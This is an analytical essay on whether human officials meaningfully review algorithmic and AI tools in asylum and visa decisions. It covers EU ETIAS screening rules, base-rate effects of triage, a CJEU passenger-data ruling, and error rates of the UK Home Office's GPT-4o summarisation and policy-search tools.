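Suppose a tool wrongly recommends refusal for 10 of every 100 people who ought to receive protection, and a caseworker working without it would also wrongly refuse 10 of the same 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will on average agree with only one of the tool's ten wrong refusals. But if the tool was trained on her office's records, and she learned her job in that office, their mistakes may coincide. She could then confirm all ten without ever deferring to the software, and more time or authority would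 not help her catch them.

Researchers can test whether officials are independent of a tool by asking them to decide files without seeing its output, then checking whether the officials and the tool make the same errors. A strong overlap would show that these officials are not independent of the tool. The no-outside thesis is the much stronger claim that nobody is. A reviewer who has never seen the tool's recommendation, reaches the opposite conclusion and persuades a court would seem to refute it.

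A defender could reply that the same society and legal training formed the reviewer and the court too. But if every possible disagreement counts as part of the system, no observation could count against the thesis, and the thesis is no longer about software. This also creates a problem for the critic, who needs a standpoint outside the system to describe what it has done to everyone else.

### Why asylum is a hard case

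Anyone can expose the false match in Esi Boateng's hypothetical visa case by comparing two dates of birth. Asylum decisions seldom allow such a check. To count as a refugee, a person must have a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. Refugee status determination, the procedure for deciding this, therefore assesses a future risk, and the main evidence is often the applicant's own account. The standard of proof is low. Kinchin notes that British law requires a "reasonable degree of likelihood" and American law a "reasonable possibility".

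Kinchin follows the legal scholar Hilary Evans Cameron in describing the reasoning as abductive, meaning that the decision-maker looks for the best explanation of incomplete evidence instead of building on proven facts. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Karanakaran* (2000). It wanted officials to weigh everything together at the end, including their doubts, rather than discard each uncertain fact along the way.

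Evans Cameron points out that two sides offer competing explanations at an ordinary trial, but only the applicant offers one in an asylum case. The rival explanation, commonly that the applicant is an economic migrant who is lying, stays in the official's mind, and nobody examines it because nobody has put it forward. Even without software, an institution's expectations can decide the case while the official believes she is simply weighing the evidence.

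In *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen describe a "culture of disbelief" in many countries' asylum systems, where officials start from suspicion and applicants in effect have to dispel it. They find this hard to justify because statistics frequently show that most asylum seekers are entitled to protection. A tool trained on these officials' decisions would probably reproduce their suspicion.

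They also explain that asylum lacks ground truth because individual decision-makers vary too much for their past decisions to serve as a record of correct answers. Later events don't provide one either, because a state that grants protection never finds out what would have happened if it had refused, and it may hear nothing more of the people it sends back.

Even a known outcome proves little about whether a refusal was right. Suppose the police would jail one in five people in an applicant's position. If a state sends her back and nobody arrests her, the refusal may still have been wrong, because a one-in-five chance of prison could well meet the legal standard.

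Neither a ministry nor its critics can show whether its caseworkers catch the errors that matter most. Researchers can still check whether a summary gets a date wrong, or whether two officials reach the same decision on the same file, although the officials may agree only because they share a prejudice.

Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen object to automating asylum decisions, but they would let AI deliberately influence officials to question their own judgments more. A tool could alert a decision-maker to an unusual run of refusals. It could also set out alternative explanations for each possible outcome, which would make the official's unspoken theory explicit. The migration authorities would remain responsible.

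Two researchers, Arvidsson and Noll, tried and failed to build a tool that identified bias in asylum decisions. According to Kinchin, they had to rely on the migration agency's explanations to select and prepare their data, although the agency had made the decisions they wanted to scrutinise.

### Officials were inconsistent before they had algorithms

Defenders of these tools can reply that human officials were never fully independent, and a good deal of research supports them. Kinchin describes a study by Chen and Eagel, who trained a model on more than 500,000 decisions from American asylum hearings over 32 years. The model used facts about each case, such as the applicant's nationality, and facts about the judge, such as gender, military service and the president in office at the time of appointment. It also used the weather and the news. It predicted the outcome correctly 82% of the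 time.

The 82% figure measures how accurately a model predicted the decisions and does not directly show how much the judges differed. A predictable decision is not necessarily arbitrary, because nationality is legitimately relevant to the danger a person faces. Judging whether 82% is impressive also requires knowing how often a model would be right if it always guessed the more common outcome.

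Another American study, by Dunn, predicted judges' decisions using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality, both known when a case opened. Judges whose decisions were highly predictable from these two facts tended to hold fewer hearing sessions. The researchers suspected that these judges had made up their minds early, though their cases may also have been simpler.

A French project called SupraLegem offers a fairer comparison between judges. It examined appeals in expulsion cases and found that some judges appeared more likely than others to reject them. The courts assigned the cases randomly, so these judges are unlikely to have received weaker appeals. Kinchin adds that the project led France to ban the use of machine learning to make such predictions about judges, so researchers there lost one way of detecting the problem.

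The legal test may itself invite inconsistency. Kinchin and Mougouei (2022), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?*, object that officials have to judge whether an applicant is truly afraid as well as whether she is in danger. Trauma and ordinary failings of memory can make a truthful person seem unreliable, and officials bring their own biases. Kinchin and Mougouei would drop the requirement of subjective fear, and they insist that anyone assessing AI in asylum should first ask how well the present system serves refugees.

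Even without AI, institutions can shape judgment through the categories they use. In Undark's *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees*, an opinion piece, the researcher Mona Hedaya describes a non-AI framework that helps aid agencies in Jordan compare the needs of refugee households by factors such as debt, health, housing and caring duties. Hedaya argues that agencies find it easier to act on hardship that fits these categories than on hardship that does not, however urgent. She gives no figures for how often this happens.

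All this rebuts any critique that compares software with an impartial official, because no such official ever existed, but it does not support the claim that a human makes the decision accountable. If the result depends on which judge hears the case, putting a judge or caseworker in charge of a machine is by itself a weak safeguard.

Software may also change the pattern of errors. When a hundred judges each have their own leanings, an applicant who loses before one might win before another on appeal. A tool that all hundred consult could make their decisions more consistent, which would be an improvement if it moved them towards the right answers. If it moved them towards wrong ones, the applicant would have less chance of finding a judge who saw her case differently.

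### Whether the critique condemns every procedure

If judgment is worthless whenever institutions have shaped it, then juries, doctors and appeal courts are no better than caseworkers with a risk score. People who hold that no judgment stands outside the system have no good answer to this objection. Defenders of the influence thesis can reply that workplaces differ in how much room they leave for disagreement, and that researchers can measure the difference.

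Two hypothetical visa offices use the same software. In Office A, a caseworker sees the software's recommendation before she opens the file. She can accept it with one click, but to reject it she must complete a form and get a supervisor's approval. In Office B, she reads the evidence and records a provisional view before she sees the recommendation, and accepting it takes as much effort as rejecting it. Training and policy shape the caseworkers in both offices, but anyone can count the extra steps and minutes that disagreement requires in Office A. In Office B, comparing provisional views with final decisions would show how often the recommendation changed a caseworker's mind.

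Researchers have figures on how often officials overrule the software used in American immigration detention. A low rate is ambiguous because the software may be good or the officials may be deferring to it. An office could find out which by planting test files with known errors, such as a match to a person with a different date of birth. If caseworkers reject these matches and accept the sound ones, they are able to disagree with the software and do so when they should.

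More disagreement is not always better. Officials who overruled the software at random would have a high override rate but protect nobody, and the French judges in the SupraLegem project evidently had plenty of room to differ from one another. In asylum cases, there is also no way to test officials by planting a file with a known right answer, because the answer depends on future persecution.

An office could instead examine how its officials reason. Evans Cameron, as Kinchin reports, proposes that decision-makers compare the possible explanations, ask how thoroughly they have looked for others, and consider the consequences of being wrong. They would accept the applicant's account unless a rival explanation was decisively stronger. An official who suspected an applicant of lying would have to state that theory and defend it. A tribunal could then question the theory, whether it came from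 a risk score, the official's colleagues or her own experience.

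## How automated sorting decides which cases officials examine

The official claim depends first on cases reaching a caseworker, because she can't correct a mistake in a case she never sees. In some immigration systems, software decides whether an official examines a case at all, or how closely. Fully automated decisions in this field are generally approvals, but software still chooses which applicants must go through an official's examination.

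### ETIAS from application to decision

ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa, is a useful example because legislation sets out each step. It is not yet running. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported another postponement in August. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has since told member states that ETIAS will start in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, but the Commission has not fixed a date. In early December, Prompt Media's *UE pregătește pașaportul digital* (2026) still described it as a future system. There is therefore no record of how its reviewers behave, only the rules they will work under, which come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) and its later amendments.

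Suppose an electrician from Belgrade named Marko Ilić wants to spend a weekend in Vienna. He fills in an online form with his name, date and place of birth, sex, nationality, parents' first names, passport details, address, level of education and type of job. He must also disclose certain criminal convictions, stays in conflict zones and orders to leave a country, in most cases from the past ten years. The system records his IP address.

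Software then compares his answers with three kinds of information:

- Existing records. These include EU databases of wanted people, banned travellers, border crossings, visa applications and asylum seekers, as well as data from the police agency Europol and two Interpol databases of travel documents. In 2021 the European Union added alerts about people whom a member state has ordered to leave.
- A watchlist of people whom the authorities suspect of terrorism or other serious crime, or have grounds to believe will commit it.
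- Screening rules, which the Regulation calls "an algorithm enabling profiling". They look for combinations of age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and type of job that officials have associated with a security, immigration or epidemic risk.

Because of the screening rules, Ilić can trigger a hit even if no authority has ever recorded anything about him. The rules may use nationality, but they may not rely on sex or age alone, or use information that reveals race, religion or political opinion.

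Ilić might struggle to find out which records count. The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026), a guide that corrects press coverage, lists reports of checks against international databases as a media mistake. But the Regulation requires checks against Interpol's databases, and *Pre-travel Screening of Visa-exempt Visitors for Security and Migration Risks*, a page by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, mentions them too.

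If the software finds no hit, it issues the authorisation and no official looks at the application. eu-LISA expects to process most applications within minutes.

A hit normally goes first to a central unit at the EU's border agency, whose staff have up to 12 hours to check that the applicant's data really match the record or rule that triggered it. They should catch and delete a false match like the one in Esi Boateng's hypothetical visa case, and the system would then issue the authorisation automatically. The check offers much less protection against a bad screening rule. If a rule singles out Serbian tradesmen in their thirties and Ilić is one, his data do match, even if the reason for the rule is poor.

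A confirmed hit goes to the national unit of one member state, usually the one that supplied the record. An official there decides whether to issue the authorisation, in most cases within 96 hours of the application. She can ask for documents and, very rarely, an interview. If a screening rule caused the hit, she must assess the risk individually and may not refuse Ilić just because he fits the profile. She must record her reasons, and he can appeal a refusal.

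Some hits leave her no such choice. She must refuse if an EU police and border database lists the passport as stolen or contains an alert banning the traveller from entry. She must also refuse if another member state, consulted about a record it supplied, gives a negative opinion, although a country can, in exceptional cases, issue an authorisation limited to its own territory. A person handles these files, but she must ordinarily refuse however much or little risk she thinks the traveller poses.

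### Approving by software and refusing by hand

According to the Regulation's preamble, "the vast majority" of applications are expected to receive a positive answer automatically, and no application may be refused through automated processing alone. The claim that a human decides would therefore be false for most ETIAS applications, but it should be true for every refusal. Human involvement in refusals, if meaningful, is also enough to keep them outside the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR.

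There is a good case for approving applications automatically when they raise no doubts. Officials can spend their time on the doubtful ones, and a traveller who gets what she asked for has little reason to want an official to read her file. If an approval was a mistake, a border guard can still turn the traveller away, even with an authorisation.

However, an examination burdens the traveller even when it ends in approval. One traveller gets an answer in minutes, while another with an equally clean record waits four days, sends documents to a foreign authority and perhaps misses a flight. Both appear in the statistics as approvals. If the second traveller's nationality or job caused the delay, the official's approval does not undo it.

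### Triage when an official handles every application

Software can also influence the outcome when a person reviews every case. Palmiotto notes that under the EU's revised visa rules, an algorithm will apply risk indicators similar to those in ETIAS, but a caseworker will still process each application by hand. This system meets the first condition more fully than ETIAS does, but it also matters how much attention the caseworker gives each file and whether software determines that.

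Between 2015 and 2020, the British visa streaming tool placed applicants in one of three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised those rated higher risk more closely. Closer scrutiny can change a result, which the Home Office overlooked when it defended the tool as only allocating applications. Suppose two applicants have the same unexplained deposit in their bank statements, but the caseworker has time to read only one set closely. Only that applicant has to explain the deposit, even if the caseworker makes both decisions herself and applies the same standard to each.

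No court ruled on this defence, or on the Home Office's claim that the tool complied with the Equality Act 2010. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove had challenged the tool in court, but in August 2020, before the hearing, the Home Office promised to stop using it and review it. Palmiotto adds that the full details of the algorithm remain unknown, so outsiders cannot calculate how much nationality affected an applicant's chances.

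Canada's immigration department sorts applications for temporary resident (visitor) visas by risk level to prioritise them. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish this system from Chinook, a tool that condenses files for officers. They argue that triage shapes how applications enter the process and what happens to them next. Unlike the Home Office, the Canadian department published an assessment of its sorting system.

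### What officials see and what they miss

An example with invented figures shows how sorting affects the people who review its results. Of 100,000 people who apply to travel, 500 are true concerns, meaning that a fully informed official would refuse them. The software is fairly accurate, flagging 90% of the true concerns and 5% of everyone else.

The software flags 450 of the 500 true concerns. It also flags 5% of the other 99,500 applicants, or 4,975 people. Officials therefore examine 5,425 files, of which 450, or 8.3%, are true concerns. They never see the 50 true concerns that the software missed.

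The 90% figure is the chance that the software flags a true concern, not the chance that a flagged person is one, which is about one in twelve. An official who confuses the two will treat a flagged person as almost certainly a problem. Another official, after months of clearing eleven of every twelve flagged files, may start to clear them quickly and miss the true concern, which will look much like the rest. Both responses are understandable, and the figures are not enough to predict which will be more common.

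If true concerns are rarer, they make up an even smaller share of the queue. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings by non-EU visitors, gives some idea of real numbers. Between October 2025 and early December 2026, it logged more than 260 million entries and exits, over 94,000 refusals of entry and just over 2,000 people identified as security threats, according to WAM's *EU border system records more than 94,000 entry refusals* (2026). That is roughly one refusal for every 2,800 crossings. These figures cannot predict what ETIAS will find, because they count crossings rather than applicants and include travellers who already hold visas. If only 50 of the 100,000 imagined applicants were true concerns, the same software would send officials about 5,040 files, of which fewer than 1% would be true concerns.

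Sorting saves a great deal of work. At fifteen minutes a file, officials would need 25,000 hours to read all 100,000 applications and about 1,360 hours to read only the flagged ones. This saving is a large part of why agencies use such a system, and it gives them an interest in keeping the number of flags down. Before Europol or a member state adds someone to the ETIAS watchlist, it must estimate how the entry would affect the proportion of applications that need manual processing.

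Suppose the agency makes its software less sensitive, so that it flags only 2.5% of harmless applicants but also just 80% of true concerns. Officials now examine about 2,890 files, and nearly 14% of them are true concerns. The system looks better to the officials because they have about half as many files to examine and fewer false alarms, but the number of true concerns that nobody examines has doubled from 50 to 100.

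Officials who review only flagged cases can clear people the software wrongly flagged, but they cannot stop people it wrongly passed. Spot checks on unflagged files would help, but they take a lot of work. In the original example, about one in 1,900 of the 94,575 unflagged files is a missed case, so an official who read a thousand of them at random would probably find none.

The Entry/Exit System can identify an approved visitor who overstays, so the agency can learn that its immigration rules failed to flag him. It can't check a refusal this way. A refused applicant never travels, so nobody can observe whether he would have gone home on time.

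### Evidence that review catches false matches

Some of the strongest evidence for human review comes from the EU's screening of airline passengers. Under a 2016 law, airlines send booking data to a passenger information unit in each member state. Software at the unit checks the data against databases and pre-determined criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit's staff then examine each match before passing it to the police or another authority.

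The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) considered this system in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case referred by Belgium's constitutional court. Citing a European Commission document, the judges noted that individual review had found a "fairly substantial" number of matches to be wrong. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people identified had been wrongly matched. Without individual review, the units would have reported all of them to the authorities.

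The rejection of five matches out of six is good evidence that reviewers were not simply approving whatever the software produced. It does not show how often they were right, because nobody in the judgment re-examined the matches they upheld or discarded, and the figure excludes passengers whom the software failed to flag. It also combines database matches with matches to the pre-determined criteria. A reviewer can often disprove a database match by comparing dates of birth, but when a passenger does fit a risk profile, the reviewer has to judge whether the profile gives any reason to suspect him. The combined figure is therefore weak evidence of how officials would handle hits from the ETIAS screening rules.

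The European digital rights network EDRi draws the opposite conclusion from the same number, arguing in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that an error rate of five in six should itself be ample evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable. The base-rate example shows why this does not follow. Eleven out of twelve flags in that example were false even though the software caught 90% of true concerns and flagged only 5% of other people. When the thing sought is rare, most matches will be false unless the software is extraordinarily accurate. Judging whether the screening is worthwhile also requires knowing how many passengers it flagged, what happened to them, and how many real suspects it found that the police would otherwise have missed.

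The judges accepted that errors limited the system's suitability but did not think they made it unsuitable, because it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. They held that its suitability "essentially depends" on the proper functioning of the human check. Because so much rested on this check, they attached conditions to it:

- Staff must review every match individually, looking for discriminatory results as well as false matches.
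- They must not pass a match on unless it supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.
- Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, so that different reviewers treat similar passengers alike.
- The unit must document its reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful.
- Authorities that act on a match must give preference, where the two conflict, to the reviewer's conclusion over the software's.
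- Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. They need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but a court that hears their case must be able to examine them.

The judgment also bars machine-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention or review, because the criteria must be "pre-determined". The judges were concerned partly that staff might be unable to understand why such a system had produced a match, which could make their review redundant. On this reasoning, only some kinds of software allow human review, so an agency that wants to rely on that review has to choose its software accordingly.

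These conditions come from an interpretation of the law on passenger data and do not automatically apply to visas or ETIAS, but they are much more demanding than a general promise that an official looks at each case. They cover what the reviewer must look for, the standard she applies and the weight of her conclusion, and they require records that someone else can inspect.

### Who reviews the sorting rule

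An official who examines one file at a time can decide every case correctly and still take part in unequal treatment. In the next version of the example, the 100,000 applicants come in equal numbers from two countries, A and B, with the same share of true concerns. The software catches 90% of the true concerns from each country but wrongly flags 8% of harmless applicants from A and only 2% from B. The overall totals do not change.

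| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| True concerns | 250 | 250 |
| True concerns flagged | 225 | 225 |
| Harmless applicants flagged | 3,980 | 995 |
| Files officials examine | 4,205 | 1,220 |
| Share of flagged applicants who are true concerns | 5.4% | 18.4% |

If the officials make no mistakes, they approve all the harmless applicants they examine. But harmless applicants from A are still four times as likely to be examined, and officials cannot see this from any single file.

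The extra scrutiny also produces extra refusals if the officials sometimes err. Suppose that, among the people they examine, they refuse everyone who poses a true concern and wrongly refuse 5% of those who are harmless, regardless of country. They will then refuse 424 applicants from A and about 275 from B. Applicants from A are over 50% more likely to be refused, although they pose no greater risk and the officials treated every file alike.

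The last row of the table shows that a flag on someone from A is correct much less often than a flag on someone from B, which suggests that the rule flags people from A too readily. To find and correct this, someone has to add up the results by nationality and have the authority to change the rule. The caseworker usually has neither the totals nor the authority.

The Court of Justice of the European Union asked passenger-data reviewers to check that the criteria and databases were not discriminatory, which is hard to do from individual matches. Passenger-data units and the authorities they work with must also review the criteria regularly and use their experience to reduce false matches. Each unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority can audit them. The ban on discrimination extends to neutrally worded criteria that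 put people with a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin or religion, at a particular disadvantage.

ETIAS divides the work of defining risk among several bodies. The Commission specifies the risks and must review them at least every six months. The central unit then writes the risk indicators after consulting a screening board made up of the national units, the border agency and Europol. The central unit also audits its own indicators, including their effect on fundamental rights. An independent fundamental rights board can see these audits and must publish an annual report, but it can only make recommendations to the screening board, which also has an advisory role.

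The central unit's annual statistics may not show a problem like the one in the table. The European Parliament and Council required it to publish refusals by applicants' country, but manually processed applications only by the member state that handled them. The 3,980 harmless people from A would be spread across the national units' totals. The fundamental rights board might find the pattern in the audits if the central unit has looked for it.

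The rules also allow past decisions to reinforce themselves. When the Commission defines the risks, it may use statistics showing "abnormal rates" of ETIAS refusals for a specific group of travellers. In the example, the higher refusal rate for A comes entirely from the extra scrutiny, yet the Commission could cite that rate as a reason to continue the scrutiny. Overstay statistics offer a partial safeguard, because the Entry/Exit System can record overstays by people whom ETIAS never flagged. If visitors from A went home on time as often as visitors from B, the Commission could see that the immigration rule was wrong. Security rules have no comparable check, because the events they concern are too rare to compare countries reliably.

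Canada has made it easier for outsiders to question the rule. Its immigration department had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the visa triage tool and has published it with a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The assessment is a mostly multiple-choice questionnaire that covers, for instance, whether a system affects access to rights, uses sensitive data or includes human oversight. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

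An applicant's lawyer can at least learn from such a document that a triage tool exists and what risks the department sees in it. British applicants had nothing like it for five years. But Das and colleagues find that the assessment does not adequately capture the effects of waiting and delay, which are among the most direct effects of a tool that sets priorities. The department also has to complete the assessment before it uses a tool, when there are no results to show which nationalities the tool will send for closer examination.

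## How summaries and machine-made evidence shape what officials know

An official's decision depends on what she knows about the case. She may have a fifty-page interview transcript, along with a summary of it, a search tool's answer about the applicant's country or a software report on his accent. Any of these can help her but can also leave out or distort something that matters.

Much of the recent evidence concerns two tools the Home Office uses in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat tool that finds and summarises the government's notes on conditions in other countries. According to Open Rights Group, both use OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

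### One claim from interview to decision

Suppose a printer from Tehran named Kamran Yousefi claims asylum in Britain. He tells a caseworker, through an interpreter, that the police arrested him in 2021 for printing anti-government leaflets and released him after four days. Halfway through the interview he adds that, a month after he left Iran, the police came to his brother's flat and asked where he was.

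The visit may matter more than the arrest because it suggests that the police are still looking for Yousefi. According to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), British caseworkers first decide whether an applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that makes him fear persecution. They then decide whether he is reasonably likely to be persecuted if he returns.

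ACS now turns the transcript into a short summary, which mentions the arrest but not the visit. The lawyers cite research showing that language models can miss material in the middle of a long text and handle implied meaning poorly. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) also raises concerns about interviews with people whose first language is not English. These are reasons to expect omissions, but none comes from a test of ACS itself.

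Yousefi can correct the interview record, but the record is complete, so he finds nothing wrong with it. He never sees the summary. A Home Office specialist might compare the summary with the transcript, but specialists check very few summaries.

The caseworker has the best chance of noticing that the summary omits the visit. She will find it if she reads the whole transcript, and she may remember it if she conducted the interview. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that 73% of asylum caseworkers surveyed by the borders inspectorate in 2025 said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same person conducts the interview and decides the claim. But if some time has passed since the interview, she may treat the summary as a reminder of everything important the applicant told her.

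The omission can then affect her research. She knows only about an old arrest, so she asks APS how Iran treats people whom the police once detained over leaflets. She doesn't ask about people the police are still looking for, so even an accurate answer may leave out what she needs to know.

If the official refuses Yousefi's claim because nobody in Iran seems interested in him any more, he will see the mistake when he reads her letter. He will probably conclude that she ignored or disbelieved him, because nobody has told him that a summary exists.

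Information can also be lost before any software is involved. If an interviewer cuts an answer short, a caseworker cannot recover the rest by reading the whole file. Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that caseworkers under time pressure asked applicants to limit their answers and failed to explore important facts. Most of those surveyed thought the two-hour target for interviews was too short, although the Home Office says it has allowed up to three hours since November 2024.

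### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two asylum units and compared caseworkers who used it with colleagues who did not.

| | ACS | APS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | Two eight-week phases, May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
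| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes of reviewing transcripts | 37 minutes of searching for country information |

The Home Office chose available units rather than a representative sample of the asylum service, and the caseworkers logged their own cases. It acknowledges that the time savings are therefore estimates from small, self-reported trials.

Technical specialists read every ACS summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases continued without a summary. The Home Office has not published how many of those summaries contained invented facts and how many left something out. The lawyers called the figure "worryingly high" for decisions that could return someone to persecution.

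The Home Office re-examined a sample of decisions from the pilot and found that a similar proportion passed its quality checks with and without ACS. But the caseworkers had used only summaries that a specialist had already approved. In the national rollout, specialists have checked only a small sample of summaries, so the pilot tested a safer arrangement than the one now in use.

The quality check was also indirect, because the Home Office used Calibre, its ordinary system for scoring casework. It did not publish the sample size. Tuckett later found that several units were not carrying out the required checks on the specialists who assess quality. The Open Rights Group lawyers argue that the department should have measured whether the summaries correctly identified the relevant facts.

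Caseworkers had mixed views of ACS. In the survey after the first phase, 77% said it helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also found that 23%, or about six of the 26 people who replied, were not fully confident in the summaries, even though the summaries had already passed a specialist's check.

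None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought ACS had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that it had no influence, because a caseworker who relied on a summary without noticing that it left something out would have no reason to think it had misled her.

APS users were somewhat more confident. Of the 39 who replied, 79% said its answers accurately reflected the country notes, and 5% said they were not confident in its accuracy. The lawyers point out that these figures measure confidence. A caseworker can be confident in a wrong answer, and the pilot report gives no independently measured error rate for APS.

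### What happened after the rollout

All asylum caseworkers have had APS since July 2025 and ACS since April 2026. A week before ACS went live, the minister Alex Norris cited the pilot's 9% figure when asked about error rates, according to Parallel Parliament. Later figures come mainly from a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, which used parliamentary questions from two MPs, ministerial letters and freedom of information requests.

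Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. At the first review, 22% failed. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of those failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports 139 passes and 45 failures at the first review, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for.

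Illingworth also quotes the department's definition of a failed summary, which is one that specialists judge "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. If a specialist found Yousefi's summary useful and consistent with his transcript, it would pass even without mentioning the police visit.

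Open Rights Group describes the live failure rates, 22% at the first stage and 15% at the second, as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The 15% represents the 30 summaries out of 203 that failed both stages. The comparison is imprecise because the pilot's 9% explicitly included summaries with missing information, while the live definition includes summaries that are simply unhelpful. The 15% is probably the safer estimate because those summaries failed twice. If the department chose the sample at random, the true rate would be between about 10% and 20%.

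The organisation's best-known figure, that specialists checked 0.3% of summaries, is less certain. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the figure relies on an estimate that the department processed about 70,000 cases in those four months. That estimate looks high, since Tuckett reports that fewer than 50,000 cases were awaiting an initial decision in November 2025. If ACS produced 20,000 summaries, specialists would have checked about 1% of them.

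Checking 203 randomly chosen summaries would give a fair estimate of the error rate whether the total was 20,000 or 70,000. But it would not help applicants whose summaries nobody checked. At a failure rate of 15%, even 20,000 summaries would include 3,000 faulty ones.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If the sample is at all representative, caseworkers either missed most of the faulty summaries or didn't report them.

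APS is now checked less than ACS. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing APS, as Parallel Parliament records. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

Applicants are poorly placed to correct errors in the AI output. Norris told Parliament in April that the Home Office does not give them details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this, according to Parallel Parliament. Turley confirmed in August that it does not specifically tell them about AI. The Open Rights Group lawyers want applicants to see the output before the decision, so that they or their advisers can correct it. This would probably work for Yousefi, because he knows what he told the interviewer.

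### The Home Office's reply and the inspectorate's position

The Home Office's main reply is still that caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only assist them. Bot Mutiny reports that the Home Office also told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

The department also relies on its rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence. Norris told Parliament that the department's quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document submitted in support of a claim. But Tuckett reports that the routine target is to check only 2% of decisions. A checker may also find it hard to tell from a refusal letter whether its writer read the transcript or a good summary.

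Outsiders have had limited success in getting more information. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office allowed the Home Office to withhold material about its evaluation of the pilots, partly because the material concerned the formulation of government policy. By October the regulator was investigating the department's separate refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and were trained on them.

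The borders inspectorate has not yet given a full assessment. Tuckett's inspectors worked between June and December 2025, before the ACS rollout. They said AI in asylum casework was in its infancy and found that the effectiveness and reliability of APS "varied".

Their survey of caseworkers closed in August 2025, a few weeks after APS became available everywhere. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on the accuracy of the AI tools they had used, 52% agreed that the tools gave accurate and relevant information and 15% disagreed. Caseworkers were more divided on whether the tools had made them more productive, with 40% agreeing and 28% disagreeing.

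Inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, although managers said they had dealt with these cases. A caseworker's information may therefore come from tools that the official evaluations do not cover.

The inspectorate may look at the subject again. A campaigner at Open Rights Group told WIRED that the inspectorate had asked the group for more information while choosing topics for next year. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate said it knew of the concerns but could not confirm what it was considering.

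### Why checking a summary uses up the time it saves

The Home Office promises that ACS will save time and that caseworkers will still read everything, which are hard to reconcile. The Open Rights Group lawyers argue that if a caseworker must study the whole transcript to confirm the summary, it is hard to see how ACS saves time. They suspect that in practice caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent. Illingworth goes further and argues that the tool saves time only insofar as the summary replaces the transcript.

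The pilot figures do not fully support this. The saving of 23 minutes was 32% of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies an average of about 72 minutes without ACS and 49 minutes with it. Caseworkers who spent 49 minutes were probably doing more than reading a short summary. They may have read the transcript faster because they already knew the outline of the case, returned to it less often while writing their decisions, or skimmed it. The averages are consistent with all three, but the difference matters to someone like Yousefi, whose best evidence is a single answer in the middle of the transcript that a caseworker could miss by skimming.

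Some pilot users told the Home Office that they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple. Presumably these users were looking up the passages themselves, which took up much of the time the summaries saved.

Adding references would make part of the check much faster. If a summary gave 2012 as the year of Yousefi's arrest, the caseworker could click on the sentence, see the correct year and fix it in seconds. But references don't help her find a missing fact, because no sentence in the summary refers to it. To find out that the summary omits the police visit, she has to read the parts of the transcript it doesn't mention, without knowing in advance which of them matter.

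Thorough checking will also often seem pointless. If 15% of summaries are faulty, a caseworker who checks each one against the full transcript will find nothing seriously wrong about six times out of seven. She also gets little encouragement from her employer to keep checking. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and only 2% said quality. Automation bias may add to the pressure to skip checks.

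Martha Dark of Foxglove, which campaigned against the earlier visa streaming tool, told Context that a human may always make the decision, but there are still clear risks if that person bases it on inaccurate information in a summary.

### How such tools could help

Caseworkers also miss things without AI. Tuckett calculated that only 54% of the asylum decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard, against a target of 75%. The department put the figure at 62%. Inspectors who read case files found that caseworkers had recorded and assessed relevant facts poorly. Caseworkers typically left after about 11 months, so many of those deciding claims were fairly new.

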